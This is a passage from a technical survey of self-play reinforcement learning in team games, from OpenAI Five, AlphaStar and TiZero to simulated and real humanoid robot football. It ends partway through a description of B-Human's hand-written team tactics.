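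OpenAI attributes the improvement since August mainly to eight times more training. After the losses, OpenAI had also doubled the size of the network's memory and improved its inputs, and these changes may have contributed too. By the time of the OG match, the program had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months. At 7.5 steps a second, that is roughly ten trillion steps.

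The network updates took about 770 petaflop/s-days (10¹⁵ operations a second for 770 days) and accounted for only about 30% of the money spent on computing. OpenAI then trained a new version from scratch with the final settings. In two months, and with about a fifth of the computation, it reached a win rate of over 98% against the final OpenAI Five. Much of the original computation therefore went into developing the system while training it, and the program that beat the champions was still far from perfect.

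### Restrictions and weaknesses

OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules decided which items to buy, which abilities to improve and how to use the courier that delivers items. The program read data directly from the game instead of looking at a screen, so it could take in everything visible at once, while a human has to click around the map. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, close to the typical human time of about 250.

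Limiting the game to 17 heroes made choosing teams much easier, because it left only 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams. The two sides pick in turn and see each other's picks, so this part of the game has perfect information. OpenAI had the program estimate its chance of winning with each pair, then used ordinary minimax search to choose the picks.

It is hard to tell how much the restrictions mattered. Early in training, a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training the system with up to 25 heroes, its play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of human players, which wasn't good enough for a match against professionals.

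OpenAI also let the public play against the program for four days. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%). People abandoned 3,140 of those games, sometimes before the fighting started, but the program still won 99.0% of the rest.

According to ONE Esports, ten of the 42 defeats came in a row against one team that used the same plan each time. Its players avoided big fights and attacked buildings in different parts of the map. They also used invisibility to escape, and killed the small computer-controlled soldiers that the program needed to support its attacks. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that more training would not fix the hand-written parts of the program, but that the program could learn to deal with invisibility.

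WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, so the program couldn't adapt to its opponents' plan. Like KataGo, the program beat the best players in normal games but had weaknesses that a patient opponent could exploit repeatedly. Self-play had produced a very strong team, but there is no reason to think it was close to a team equilibrium.

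### AlphaStar and the value of human games

StarCraft II tests how players handle hidden information and simultaneous moves, but not teamwork, because each side normally has one player. That player runs an economy and an army in real time, sees only what is near their own units, and has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained DeepMind's AlphaStar to imitate people in 971,000 recorded games, rather than starting from random play. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. League training then ran for 44 days, and the final versions ranked above 99.8% of players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls the system the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without game restrictions.

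AlphaStar had limits on how fast it could act and saw the map through a movable camera, much as human players do. It played under anonymous accounts, and its final versions played only 30 games for each of StarCraft II's three factions, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't show how well it would perform against someone who played it repeatedly.

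In smaller experiments on a single map, a version that used no data from human games reached a rating of 149, compared with 936 for imitation alone and 1,540 for reinforcement learning with full use of the human data. The main difficulty was finding new strategies. A player who has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first after switching to aircraft, and must make thousands of sensible decisions before the switch helps. But these experiments lasted 10 billion steps, about a thousandth of OpenAI Five's training, so self-play without human data might have done much better with more training.

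The experiments also measured how much circular strategies harm ordinary self-play. Ordinary self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and games against difficult past versions, but it led to more forgetting. Its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. Adding exploiters raised the rating to 1,824, enough to win about 84% of games against the mixture. Ordinary self-play could therefore produce fairly strong StarCraft II players, but training against varied opponents made them clearly better.

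During training, AlphaStar's value network received information about the opponent's side that the policy did not. In an experiment, removing this information cut the average win rate from 82% to 22%.

### Capture the flag and Honor of Kings

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied teams in which each agent saw only its own screen and couldn't communicate with its teammates outside the game. In their version of the shooting game Quake III Arena, players had to take the other team's flag and bring it back to their own base. Every match took place on a new random map.

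Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents together, drawing teammates and opponents of similar skill from the group. Each agent learned its own weights for the points the game awards for events such as picking up a flag. The program periodically replaced weak agents with altered copies of better ones, so weights that led to more wins tended to spread. A simpler self-play agent learned nothing without such rewards during the game. It improved with rewards the researchers had tuned by hand, but stayed below strong human players.

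Pairs of trained agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people with experience of such games. The agents were faster and more accurate at close range, but they still won more often than people when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level. Two professional games testers practised against a fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only 25% of their games. Jaderberg and colleagues report that training lasted 450,000 games, or a little over four years of play at five minutes a game. Self-play with separate views therefore doesn't always need thousands of years of experience, though these teams were small and their opponents weren't world champions.

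Honor of Kings is a mobile game for teams of five that resembles Dota 2. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes it as simpler, with a smaller map, fewer skills per hero and shorter games. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a program with a pool of 40 heroes beat top human players by a statistically significant margin, which suggests that OpenAI Five's small pool of heroes wasn't a fundamental limit of self-play. The program learned through self-play on a curriculum and through distillation, in which one network learns to copy several specialised ones. It chose its heroes with Monte Carlo tree search because there were too many possible teams to check them all.

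An earlier program played the game one-on-one. According to *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the program gathered the equivalent of about 500 years of human play per hero each day.

The table compares the four games.

| Game | Features shared with football | Help for the program | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 | Teams of five, hidden areas, chance, simultaneous moves | Extra rewards, 17 of 117 heroes, some hand-written decisions, direct access to game data | About 45,000 years of play; 770 petaflop/s-days for network updates |
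| StarCraft II | Hidden areas and simultaneous moves, but one player a side and very little chance | 971,000 human games, rewards for following human strategies, direct access to game data | 44 days on 384 of Google's AI chips |
| Capture the flag | Small teams, separate views, simultaneous moves, random maps | Rewards for events during the game, with learned weights | 450,000 five-minute games with a population of 30 |
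| Honor of Kings | Teams of five, hidden areas, chance, simultaneous moves | A pool of 40 heroes; direct access to game data in the one-against-one version | About 500 years of play per hero per day, one against one |

### What still separates football from these games

Dota 2 shows that self-play can succeed in a game that combines chance, hidden information and teamwork. If self-play does badly at football, those three features can't be the whole explanation. Berner and colleagues conjecture that their methods could solve any continuous zero-sum game between two teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of the game can run in parallel. Google Research Football seems to meet these conditions, but one success in a restricted version of Dota 2 is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

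A Dota 2 team can have more combinations of actions to choose from than a football team, despite having fewer players. In the games against OG, the average number of actions available to a hero was between 8,000 and 80,000, depending on the hero. Five heroes therefore had at least 8,000⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, combinations, compared with 116 trillion for eleven players in Google Research Football. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty of Dota 2, because many of the actions are nearly identical, such as aiming at neighbouring spots. Football's larger teams still make it harder to discover a joint tactic by chance.

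The difference in rewards is probably more important. A game of Dota 2 continues until one side destroys the other's main building, so even two unskilled teams eventually produce a winner. Agents are also rewarded during the game for useful actions such as earning gold and destroying towers. A football match can end in a draw, and possession and territory are less reliable signs of progress, since a team can have plenty of both and still lose. The Generals.io program learned from results alone, but it needed an easier start and a game that always ends with a winner.

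All these programs had exact simulators, though not always fast ones. OpenAI ran each game of Dota 2 at about half its normal speed so that it could run more games at once. Each game advanced fewer than four steps a second, compared with about 1,600 for Google Research Football on a six-core machine. A thousand such machines could simulate ten trillion steps of football in about eleven weeks, not counting the time the networks need to choose actions. Simulator speed therefore doesn't explain weak play in Google Research Football. The lack of an exact simulator is a real obstacle for human football, because a team can't play real matches for 45,000 years.

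Computation may explain much of the remaining gap. When Kurach and colleagues compared training methods in Google Research Football, their longest runs lasted 500 million steps, about one twenty-thousandth of OpenAI Five's total. OpenAI Five was still losing to professionals after about 10,000 years of play, so a football program that plays badly after a much shorter run may not have trained for long enough.

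## Self-play in simulated eleven-a-side football

In 2020, Google and Manchester City ran a contest for Google Research Football programs on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. More than 1,000 teams entered. Their programs played full eleven-a-side matches, but each controlled only one player at a time while the simulator's built-in code moved the teammates. This avoided much of the difficulty of teamwork, because each program chose among 19 actions at each step instead of trillions of combinations of actions for the whole team. The winner, WeKick, combined imitation learning with league training, the method used to train AlphaStar.

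TiKick, which followed in 2021, controlled all ten outfield players. Its developers trained it on recordings they had made of WeKick's matches. In *TiZero* (2023), Lin, Huang and colleagues argue that imitation limits a program to the skill of the players it copies. But in their own tests, TiKick did much better than WeKick, perhaps because it could direct the whole team.

TiKick's players could also get help by using the 20th action, which hands a decision to the simulator's built-in code. Song and colleagues advise against this because the research is meant to test whether a program can learn to make such decisions itself.

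### Beating the built-in team

Learning from scratch turned out to be possible with fairly modest equipment, at least against the built-in opponent. In their 2023 study of population training, Song and colleagues trained ten players against its hardest setting. The team reached an 80% win rate in about 16 hours on a machine with one GPU, and in under five hours on a larger one with eight. (The win rates of 45% to 60% in their later benchmark came from runs that stopped after 100 million steps.)

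The learned team won with a crude style of play. When the opponents had the ball, all ten of its players moved into the opponents' half, leaving the attackers offside. The built-in code controlling the opponents sometimes fails to detect offside, so their attackers kept getting caught. The learned team then took the free kick and sent one player charging towards goal. A competent opponent could easily exploit the lack of defenders.

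Song and colleagues then tried to improve their team with policy-space response oracles, but they kept the built-in team in the population, which preserved the bad habit. The 16th policy kept two players back to defend and lost to the built-in team. The 17th gave up defending and beat it again. Bonuses for defending didn't help, because a half-learned defence couldn't stop the built-in team's attack, while the offside trick worked straight away.

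They got better results after removing the built-in opponent and training in three stages:

1. They trained several populations with different extra rewards, to get a range of playing styles.
2. They picked promising policies and trained them against opponents chosen to teach particular skills.
3. They used league training to improve the teams' general play.

The second stage helped most clearly with passing. A bonus for passing had produced many pointless passes, and a penalty for losing the ball would have discouraged passing altogether. Training against a team that pressed hard taught players to pass without the bonus or the penalty, because holding on to the ball no longer worked. In the third stage, each new policy took one or two days to reach an 80% win rate, and the teams learned to defend zones and cross the ball from the wings.

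Population training can also escape the cycles that programs A and B showed. Song and colleagues started a five-a-side trial with only the built-in team. The first new policy beat the built-in team, and the second beat the first but lost to the built-in team. But after the 11th round, training produced policies that beat every other policy in the population. This was one trial with small teams, but it suggests that such cycles needn't stop progress in football.

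The rarity of goals also made training harder. Song and colleagues found that five-a-side teams rewarded only for goals learned to keep the ball without attacking. These teams conceded early in training, before they had learned to score, and became too cautious. The problem was milder at eleven-a-side, possibly because having more players makes a lucky first goal more likely.

Song and colleagues trained eleven-a-side agents most reliably with a discount factor of γ = 1, which gives full weight to goals far in the future. With γ = 0.995, some runs failed because the value network's estimates became too pessimistic about conceding. Cutting the penalty for a conceded goal to a fifth of its original size rescued one of these runs. That change is reasonable against a fixed opponent, but in self-play the game would no longer be zero-sum.

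### How TiZero learned

TiZero learned to play the full match from scratch through self-play. Its ten outfield players share one policy network, which has a memory and takes each player's identity as an input. Like MAPPO, TiZero uses a central value network during training.

Training began with a curriculum of ten levels. At the first level, the learning team started close to the opponents' goal and faced slow players with little stamina. At higher levels, the team started further away and faced faster opponents, until it played a normal match against a full-strength side. At each level, the opponent was a saved copy of the policy from the level below, and the team moved up once it won often enough.

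Lin and colleagues also added several small rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Scoring or conceding a goal | +1 or −1 |
| Having the ball, per step | +0.0001 |
| A successful pass before a goal | +0.05 |
| Teammates bunching together | −0.001 |
| A player leaving the pitch | −0.001 |

Any reward one team gained this way was an equal loss for the other, so the game stayed zero-sum. A team that kept the ball for all 3,000 steps would earn 0.3, less than a third of the difference in reward between scoring a goal and conceding one. These rewards are much safer than the simulator's own zone bonus, which can be worth as much as a goal.

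The next change was to PPO's limit on how far a policy can move in one update. PPO looks at the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and stops encouraging a change once the ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. MAPPO applies this limit to each player separately. TiZero multiplies the players' ratios together and applies the limit to the product:

*r* = (new probability of player 1's action / old probability) × … × (new probability of player 10's action / old probability)

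Training then maximises the average of

min(*r* *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*)

where *A* is the estimated advantage of the team's combined action, and "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest value inside it.

For example, suppose ε is 0.2 and each of the ten players becomes 5% more likely to repeat a successful action. No player has exceeded the individual limit of 20%, but the team is now 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times as likely to repeat the whole combination. TiZero's limit would take effect when each player's probability had risen by about 1.8%.

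Lin and colleagues believe that this joint objective encourages coordination. They found that it did at least as well as MAPPO in a cooking game and a game of moving particles, and that it needed 121 GB of GPU memory in football instead of 196 GB. But the team can still get stuck when improving requires all teammates to change together. Every ratio is 1 at the start of an update, so the product pushes each player in the same direction as the separate ratios would. The new limit makes the players change more cautiously as a team, but it doesn't help them find which joint changes are worth making.

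After the curriculum, TiZero chose its opponents in two alternating stages:

1. In the "challenge" stage, it played the most recently saved version in 80% of matches and older versions in the rest, until it won 80% of matches against the most recent one.
2. In the "generalise" stage, it played all the saved versions, using AlphaStar's (1 − *p*)² rule to favour those it found difficult. Once its average win rate reached 80%, it joined the saved versions and the first stage began again.

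TiZero trained only against frozen opponents, which can help teammates discover a joint response. But unlike Fictitious Cross-Play's counter policies, TiZero never restarted from scratch, so each version may have kept old behaviours from the one before.

TiZero trained for 45 days on 800 CPUs and two A100 GPUs. Song and colleagues measured about 71 steps a second for one match, including the time taken to run the players' networks. If each of TiZero's CPUs ran one match at a time at that speed, the total would be about 220 billion steps. This rough estimate is about 2% of the ten trillion steps that OpenAI Five played.

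### What TiZero achieved

Lin and colleagues compared TiZero with six other programs. The table leaves out two hand-written ones, which each won about 23% of their matches. "JiDi third place" is a program that finished third in a 2022 competition on JiDi, a Chinese website for testing game-playing programs. TrueSkill is a rating system similar to Elo.

| Program | Wins | Draws | Losses | Goals per match | Assists per match | Passes per match | Passes completed | TrueSkill |
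|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiZero | 85.0% | 8.5% | 6.5% | 3.42 | 1.30 | 19.2 | 73% | 45.2 |
| TiKick | 54.3% | 22.2% | 23.5% | 1.79 | 0.61 | 7.0 | 65% | 37.2 |
| JiDi third place | 43.0% | 23.2% | 33.8% | 1.43 | 0.35 | 4.0 | 44% | 35.0 |
| WeKick | 26.8% | 29.0% | 44.2% | 0.88 | 0.20 | 5.3 | 53% | 30.9 |
| Built-in, hardest | 15.6% | 24.8% | 59.6% | 0.52 | 0.20 | 11.5 | 66% | 24.9 |

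With TrueSkill's standard settings, an eight-point lead means winning about 91% of matches, ignoring draws. TiZero outscored its opponents by an average of 2.27 goals a match, with a standard deviation of 1.93. By the two-standard-error rule used earlier, about three matches are enough to detect an advantage that large. Luck makes it hard to tell which of two similar football teams is better, but it had little effect on how clearly TiZero's advantage over these opponents showed. TiZero also ranked first on JiDi's public leaderboard in October 2022, with a 95.8% win rate.

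The passing and assist figures are weaker evidence of teamwork than they seem. Lin and colleagues rewarded TiZero for passes that led to goals, so it would be expected to pass more. It also scored far more goals than the others, which brings more assists. About 38% of its goals were assisted, compared with 34% for TiKick and 38% for the built-in team.

Recordings of TiZero's matches give better evidence of coordination. The defenders formed a line high up the pitch to catch attackers offside, and the forwards timed their runs to meet long passes. Under pressure, the team left one forward upfield while the others defended. These examples show that separate players can learn coordinated tactics, but not how often TiZero's players used them.

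TiZero also had three important limitations. First, self-play trained only the ten outfield players, while a simple hand-written rule controlled the goalkeeper. This was partly due to the simulator, in which a goalkeeper under a learned policy gets the same actions as the other players and, according to Song and colleagues, can no longer make saves.

Second, TiZero stopped improving. The curriculum quickly brought it almost to the level of the hardest built-in team, and self-play then took it past the other programs, but its rating levelled off at around 45. The ratings came from matches against a fixed pool that included its own earlier versions, so the plateau means later versions were hardly better than the ones before them. More computation, a larger network or more varied opponents might have helped, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

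Third, it is unclear how much the two-stage choice of opponents contributed. Lin and colleagues compared it with simpler forms of self-play only in tic-tac-toe and four-by-four Connect Four, where it learned faster and finished stronger in both. But these are small games with perfect information and one player a side, so the results are weak evidence about which opponents a football team needs.

### Fictitious Cross-Play and Team-PSRO

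Fictitious Cross-Play also learned to play the full match without demonstrations. Xu and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds, training a main team and a counter team in each. The resulting team won more than 94% of its matches against both TiKick and the hardest built-in team, by an average of at least 2.7 goals.

Fictitious Cross-Play never played against the built-in team during training, yet its winning margins against the medium and hard versions were similar to those of programs that Kurach and colleagues had trained specifically to beat them. This is better evidence of general skill than Song and colleagues' early success, because Fictitious Cross-Play had no opportunity to learn the built-in team's particular mistakes.

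TiZero and Fictitious Cross-Play appeared at the same conference in 2023, but neither paper reports a match between them. Their results don't show which is stronger. TiZero's rating suggests that it would beat TiKick about as often as Fictitious Cross-Play did, but two teams can do equally well against a third even if one regularly beats the other.

Neither paper compares its finished football team with one trained by ordinary self-play, so they don't show whether the more elaborate methods were necessary. Team-PSRO, which Stephen McAleer and colleagues published in 2023, adapts policy-space response oracles to teams by training all the members of a team together against a fixed mixture of opposing teams. It beat ordinary self-play in a more direct comparison, using four-a-side matches in Google Research Football.

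That result fits the theory that self-play can leave a team stuck on tactics that no member can improve alone. It doesn't prove that this happened, because training against a mixture of opponents also helps with circular strategies. At eleven-a-side, a larger collection of saved opponents might be enough to fix circular strategies, but a stuck team would need some way for its players to change tactics together.

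### Football on one computer, and RoboCup

RoboCup's two-dimensional simulation league is closer to human football than Google Research Football is, because each of a team's eleven players is a separate program with a limited and noisy view. However, learning has played a smaller part in RoboCup. In *Scaling multi-agent reinforcement learning to eleven aside simulated robot soccer* (2022), Smit reports that teams in RoboCup's simulation leagues still relied on handcrafted strategies and used reinforcement learning only for small parts of the game.

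Smit set out to train a complete team with one CPU and one GPU. The official RoboCup simulator was too slow, so Smit built a simpler and much faster one in which 22 players still had only partial views. The players learned by self-play from random behaviour, using a version of PPO with several changes:

- All the players shared networks, so the computer could process their decisions together.
- The networks used an attention mechanism, which lets a player give more weight to some of the others, in a form whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of players.
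- The opponent's parameters were a running average of the learning team's, so the opponent changed gradually. Smit could also freeze it when necessary.
- Some matches were against older versions, as in league training.

Training was stable, and the team learned to beat a variety of handcrafted strategies. It also did better in full matches than players trained at two-a-side, so practice in small matches wasn't a complete substitute for learning with a full team. This matters because much of the research on learned football uses only a few players.

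Smit also trained a team in the official RoboCup simulator, and its results improved steadily. The thesis presents this as groundwork for future teams that could compete with the best handcrafted ones, so it is not evidence that self-play had caught up with them. The results do show that teams of eleven can learn something useful without hundreds of processors, even when the players can't see everything.

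More recent work on simulated robots has used smaller teams. Taourirte and Mia (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer*, studied four-a-side matches between simulated humanoid robots. PPO alone averaged 4.32 goals a match. Adding a second policy that planned each robot's general direction raised this to 5.26. The average rose to 5.93 when each robot also considered its neighbours' average action instead of each neighbour separately. Averaging could be useful for larger teams because the information each player has to process doesn't grow with team size. However, it loses track of what each teammate is doing, such as which one is making a run, and this matters a great deal in football.

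### No test against people

Lin, Xu, Song and their colleagues tested their eleven-a-side teams only against other programs. Self-play produced teams that beat hand-written programs and TiKick, but nobody has measured whether any of these teams is superhuman. In Dota 2, by contrast, OpenAI Five beat the world champions.

The available opponents were also fairly weak. The hardest built-in team has an obvious flaw in how it handles offside, and WeKick was designed to control one player at a time. Beating them by several goals doesn't show how TiZero would cope with an opponent that looked for its weaknesses. KataGo's losses show that a program with many wins can still have such weaknesses.

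Song and colleagues called their own teams "still immature" compared with real football tactics. But TiZero, Fictitious Cross-Play and this work all date from 2022 to 2024, and TiZero was probably trained with far less computation than OpenAI Five. These systems' shortcomings are therefore weak evidence about what self-play could achieve with more computation.

Someone playing a football video game normally controls one player at a time and leaves the rest to built-in code, while TiZero makes a separate decision for each of ten players at every step. If TiZero won, it could be because it controlled the whole team better rather than because it used better tactics. A fairer test, closer to the Dota 2 matches, would have ten experienced people on one side, each controlling one player, with time to practise together and a limit on TiZero's reaction speed. They would also need to play more than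 a couple of matches, so that they had a chance to find a weakness and use it again.

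## Robot football: bodies and imperfect simulators

In Google Research Football, a program can choose to shoot and the game moves the player's legs. A football robot has to move its own legs, usually by choosing a target angle for every joint 40 or 50 times a second. Robots mostly learn this in simulation, even though it never quite matches the real game, because training there is faster and real robots break when they fall over thousands of times.

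### Exact and approximate simulators

When a chess program moves a knight, the rules determine the next position exactly, so whatever works in its training games will also work on a real board. Backgammon adds dice, but their probabilities are known.

Let *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) be the real probability that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s*′, and let *P*̂(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) be the corresponding probability in the simulator. In a board game the two are identical. For a robot, *P*̂ is an estimate based on approximate models of contact, friction, sensors and delays.

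Kicks are especially hard to get right. According to *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026), the foot touches the ball for less than 10 milliseconds. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second has 20 milliseconds between them, so the contact can end before the robot can correct the kick. The robot also acts on delayed information. If that information is 50 milliseconds old and the ball is rolling at 2 metres a second, the ball is already 10 centimetres from the position the robot is using.

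Small errors also add up over a match. If a mismatch between simulation and reality makes a robot fall once in a hundred steps on average, it has only a 37% chance of taking a hundred steps without falling.

### How training exploits a simulator's mistakes

A policy's average result in simulation is its real result plus an error:

*J*_sim(π) = *J*_real(π) + error(π)

Training increases the policy's total score in simulation, so it rewards a trick that depends on faulty physics as readily as a real skill. Longer training gives the policy more chances to find such tricks. Self-play doesn't fix this, because the opponent trains under the same faulty physics. If one version learns to run in a way that would topple a real robot, later versions may have to run the same way to keep up.

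DeepMind trained miniature humanoid robots to play football one against one. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) report that the policy often made the robot lean forward as it walked. Leaning made the robot faster in simulation, but real robots often lost their balance and fell. Violent steps and kicks also broke the gears in the robots' knees. The researchers added a reward for staying upright and a penalty for large forces on the knees, after which the gears rarely broke.

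A badly designed reward can cause similar trouble. In *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input*, Xu, Seo and colleagues (2025) rewarded a robot for kicking the ball quickly towards the goal. They capped the reward at a ball speed of 6 metres a second so that the policy couldn't exploit it by producing enormous speeds.

### Randomised physics and faulty sensors

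The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which means training in many slightly different simulators. The policy then maximises

average over ξ of *J*(π, ξ)

where ξ stands for settings such as friction and delay, which the program draws at random.

Suppose a robot using a fast walk scores ten goals an hour when the floor's friction is between 0.75 and 0.85, but falls over on any other floor. Using a careful walk, it scores six an hour on every floor. If the simulator's friction is always 0.8, training will favour the fast walk. If friction varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.0, the fast walk works only a fifth of the time and averages two goals an hour, so training will favour the careful walk.

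This safety has a price. If the real floor does have a friction of 0.8, the careful robot gives up four goals an hour. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore varied only a few things:

| What varied in training | Range |
|---|---|
| Floor friction | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Joint angles | Offsets of up to 2.9° |
| Position of the motion sensor | Tilted by up to 2° and moved by up to 5 mm |
| Extra weight on the torso | Up to 0.5 kg, on a 3.5 kg robot |
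| Delay in observations | 10 to 50 milliseconds |
| Random pushes | One every 1 to 3 seconds |

Policies trained without the random settings and pushes fell over every one or two steps on the real robots and couldn't score. The researchers removed both together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Cameras need similar treatment. Xu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy that knew exactly where the ball was, then a "student" that learned to copy the teacher from poorer information. The student's error in locating the ball was a random draw multiplied by

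(speed of the ball in the robot's view) / *c*₁ + *c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants, so faster balls were harder to locate. The student also received the ball's position only about 10 times a second, and not at all when the ball was out of view.

Another approach is to make the simulator more accurate. Haarnoja and colleagues measured how a real motor moved a known weight and adjusted the simulated motor to match. CMU Robotics Institute's *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility* describes ASAP, a more general method for aligning simulated physics with the real world.

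### Two-a-side with simulated bodies

DeepMind's first humanoid footballers existed only in simulation. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, trained teams of two in which every player had to control 56 joints. They didn't start with self-play:

1. **Imitation.** The researchers recorded an hour and three-quarters of human football movements and cut it into clips of four to eight seconds. Separate policies learned to copy the clips, and one network then learned from all of them. This network turns a rough intention, such as a turn or a stride, into commands for the joints.
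2. **Drills.** Players practised following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a chosen spot.
3. **Self-play.** A population of 16 players met in 45-second matches, with two copies of the same player on each team. Training rewarded goals, moving towards the ball and sending the ball towards the goal. It also penalised movements that were unlike those from the drills.

The last stage took six weeks and 80 billion steps of 30 milliseconds, or about 76 years of play.

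Teamwork appeared late in training, and for roughly the first day both teammates chased the ball. By the end, exactly one of them was near the ball more than 85% of the time, while the other often ran upfield. About 6% of touches were passes, and 40% of these travelled more than 10 metres. However, in a test where passing should have helped, the player kicked towards the teammate's side only 60% of the time.

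The drills were essential. Without them, players in two of three training runs moved around by rolling on the floor. In the third, they learned to run but controlled the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. Extra rewards for passing and spreading out made the players slightly worse overall.

These players did not have to work on a real robot. They never got tired, they received the ball's exact position, and the ball bounced back off the edges of the pitch. The experiment shows that self-play can teach two bodies to cooperate in an approximate simulation of physics, but not that what they learned would also work on real robots.

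### Small robots on a real pitch

Haarnoja and colleagues took that step with one player a side, in a paper published in *Science Robotics* in April 2024. Their robots were 51 centimetres tall, had 20 joints and played on a 5-by-4-metre pitch.

One policy learned to get up from the ground, and another learned to score against an opponent that fell over almost immediately. A third policy then learned from both while playing earlier versions of itself. The researchers trained these skills before self-play because training from scratch had failed. When they rewarded only goals, the robots rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg, much like the simulated humanoids trained without drills.

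Training took ten days in total and covered about two and a half years of simulated time. The policy then ran on the real robots with no further learning. The table compares the policy with the robot's existing scripted movements.

| Skill | Scripted, real robot | Learned, real robot | Learned, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 0.51 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s | 3.19 rad/s |
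| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s | 0.73 s |
| Ball speed, standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s | 2.12 m/s |
| Ball speed, kick with a run-up | – | 2.77 m/s | – |

The researchers report that the learned robot walked 181% faster, turned 302% faster and kicked 34% harder. The first two comparisons are fair, but the third compares a kick with a run-up to one without. From a standing start, the two kicks were about equally hard.

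The differences between simulation and reality were much smaller than the gains over the scripts. In a test where the robot had to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 in reality, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Self-play also taught the robot to defend. When an opponent had the ball, the robot first walked to a position between the ball and its own goal, then approached. When the opponent was elsewhere, the robot went straight to the ball. Policies trained against past versions of themselves did slightly better against six test opponents than policies trained directly against those six.

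Fourteen cameras around the pitch supplied the robots with the position of everything on it, which removed most of the sensing problem. In an early trial with two robots a side, a player learned to stay away from the ball when its teammate was closer, but moved less nimbly.

### What single robots can do now

More recent robots are bigger and can find the ball themselves. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, trained a 1.2-metre robot with simulated vision that was noisy and sometimes missed the ball. The policy estimates the ball's position from the last second of observations. In the final second before a kick, this reduced the typical error from 34 to 19 centimetres, a big improvement for a robot whose foot is about 23 centimetres long.

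On a real pitch, the robot scored on 80–90% of its attempts from positions near the goal and 60–70% from positions further back, and it never fell. It made only ten attempts from each position, and eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Tsinghua University's team, Hephaestus, used the policy as one part of the system that won RoboCup's adult-size humanoid competition in 2025.

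Xu and colleagues' robot scored on 66.7% of its attempts across five arrangements of ball and goal. In the best shooting result that *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* cites for a full-size humanoid, shots from 3 metres away missed their target by an average of 0.73 metres, and the ball travelled at up to 13.1 metres a second. If the error grew in proportion to distance, shots from the penalty spot would miss by an average of about 2.7 metres, and a full-size goal is only 7.32 metres wide.

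A single policy can also learn several skills. *SkillX* (Ye, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained one to trap the ball, dribble and shoot, and it averaged 72.5% success across four tasks on a real robot. In simulation, it trapped the ball, dribbled past three points and then scored 81.7% of the time. But it switched skills on a fixed schedule. A match would require a system that decides when to switch and where the other players go.

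### B-Human's learned legs and hand-written tactics

RoboCup's founders wanted autonomous humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup champions by the middle of the century. *RoboCup 2014 Humanoid League* specifies that the match should follow FIFA's official rules. RoboCup's humanoid competition began in 2002, and full teams followed 24 years later.

On 5 July 2026, B-Human from Bremen beat HTWK Robots from Leipzig 4–0 in Incheon, South Korea. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls it the first eleven-a-side match between humanoid robots. It was a one-half demonstration after the official competition, according to DFKI, the German research centre that runs B-Human with the University of Bremen. Smith's *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026* (2026) notes that both teams used robots from the same manufacturer, so better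 hardware probably doesn't explain the result.

B-Human's regular matches had three or five players a side. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 of them from four competitions. The team won all 24, by a combined 283 goals to 12.

B-Human used reinforcement learning for walking, kicking and getting up. People designed the rules for everything the players do together. During a match, the system works roughly like this:

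1. **See and share.** Each robot estimates its own position and those of the ball and the other robots. It sends some of this to its teammates by radio.
2. **Choose a formation.** The designers wrote a list of formations, such as one defender, one midfielder and two forwards. The robots vote to switch when the ball has been far enough forward or back for long enough, or when the number of players changes.
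3. **Assign positions.** Each robot works out who should go where for the whole team, using the positions its teammates last sent.
4. **Choose who plays the ball.** This is normally the robot that can get behind the ball fastest, facing the opponents' goal. The others keep their places in the formation.
5. **Adjust positions.** Each of the others has its own zone and looks for the best spot in it. Defenders, for example, favour places between the ball and their own goal and mark dangerous opponents.
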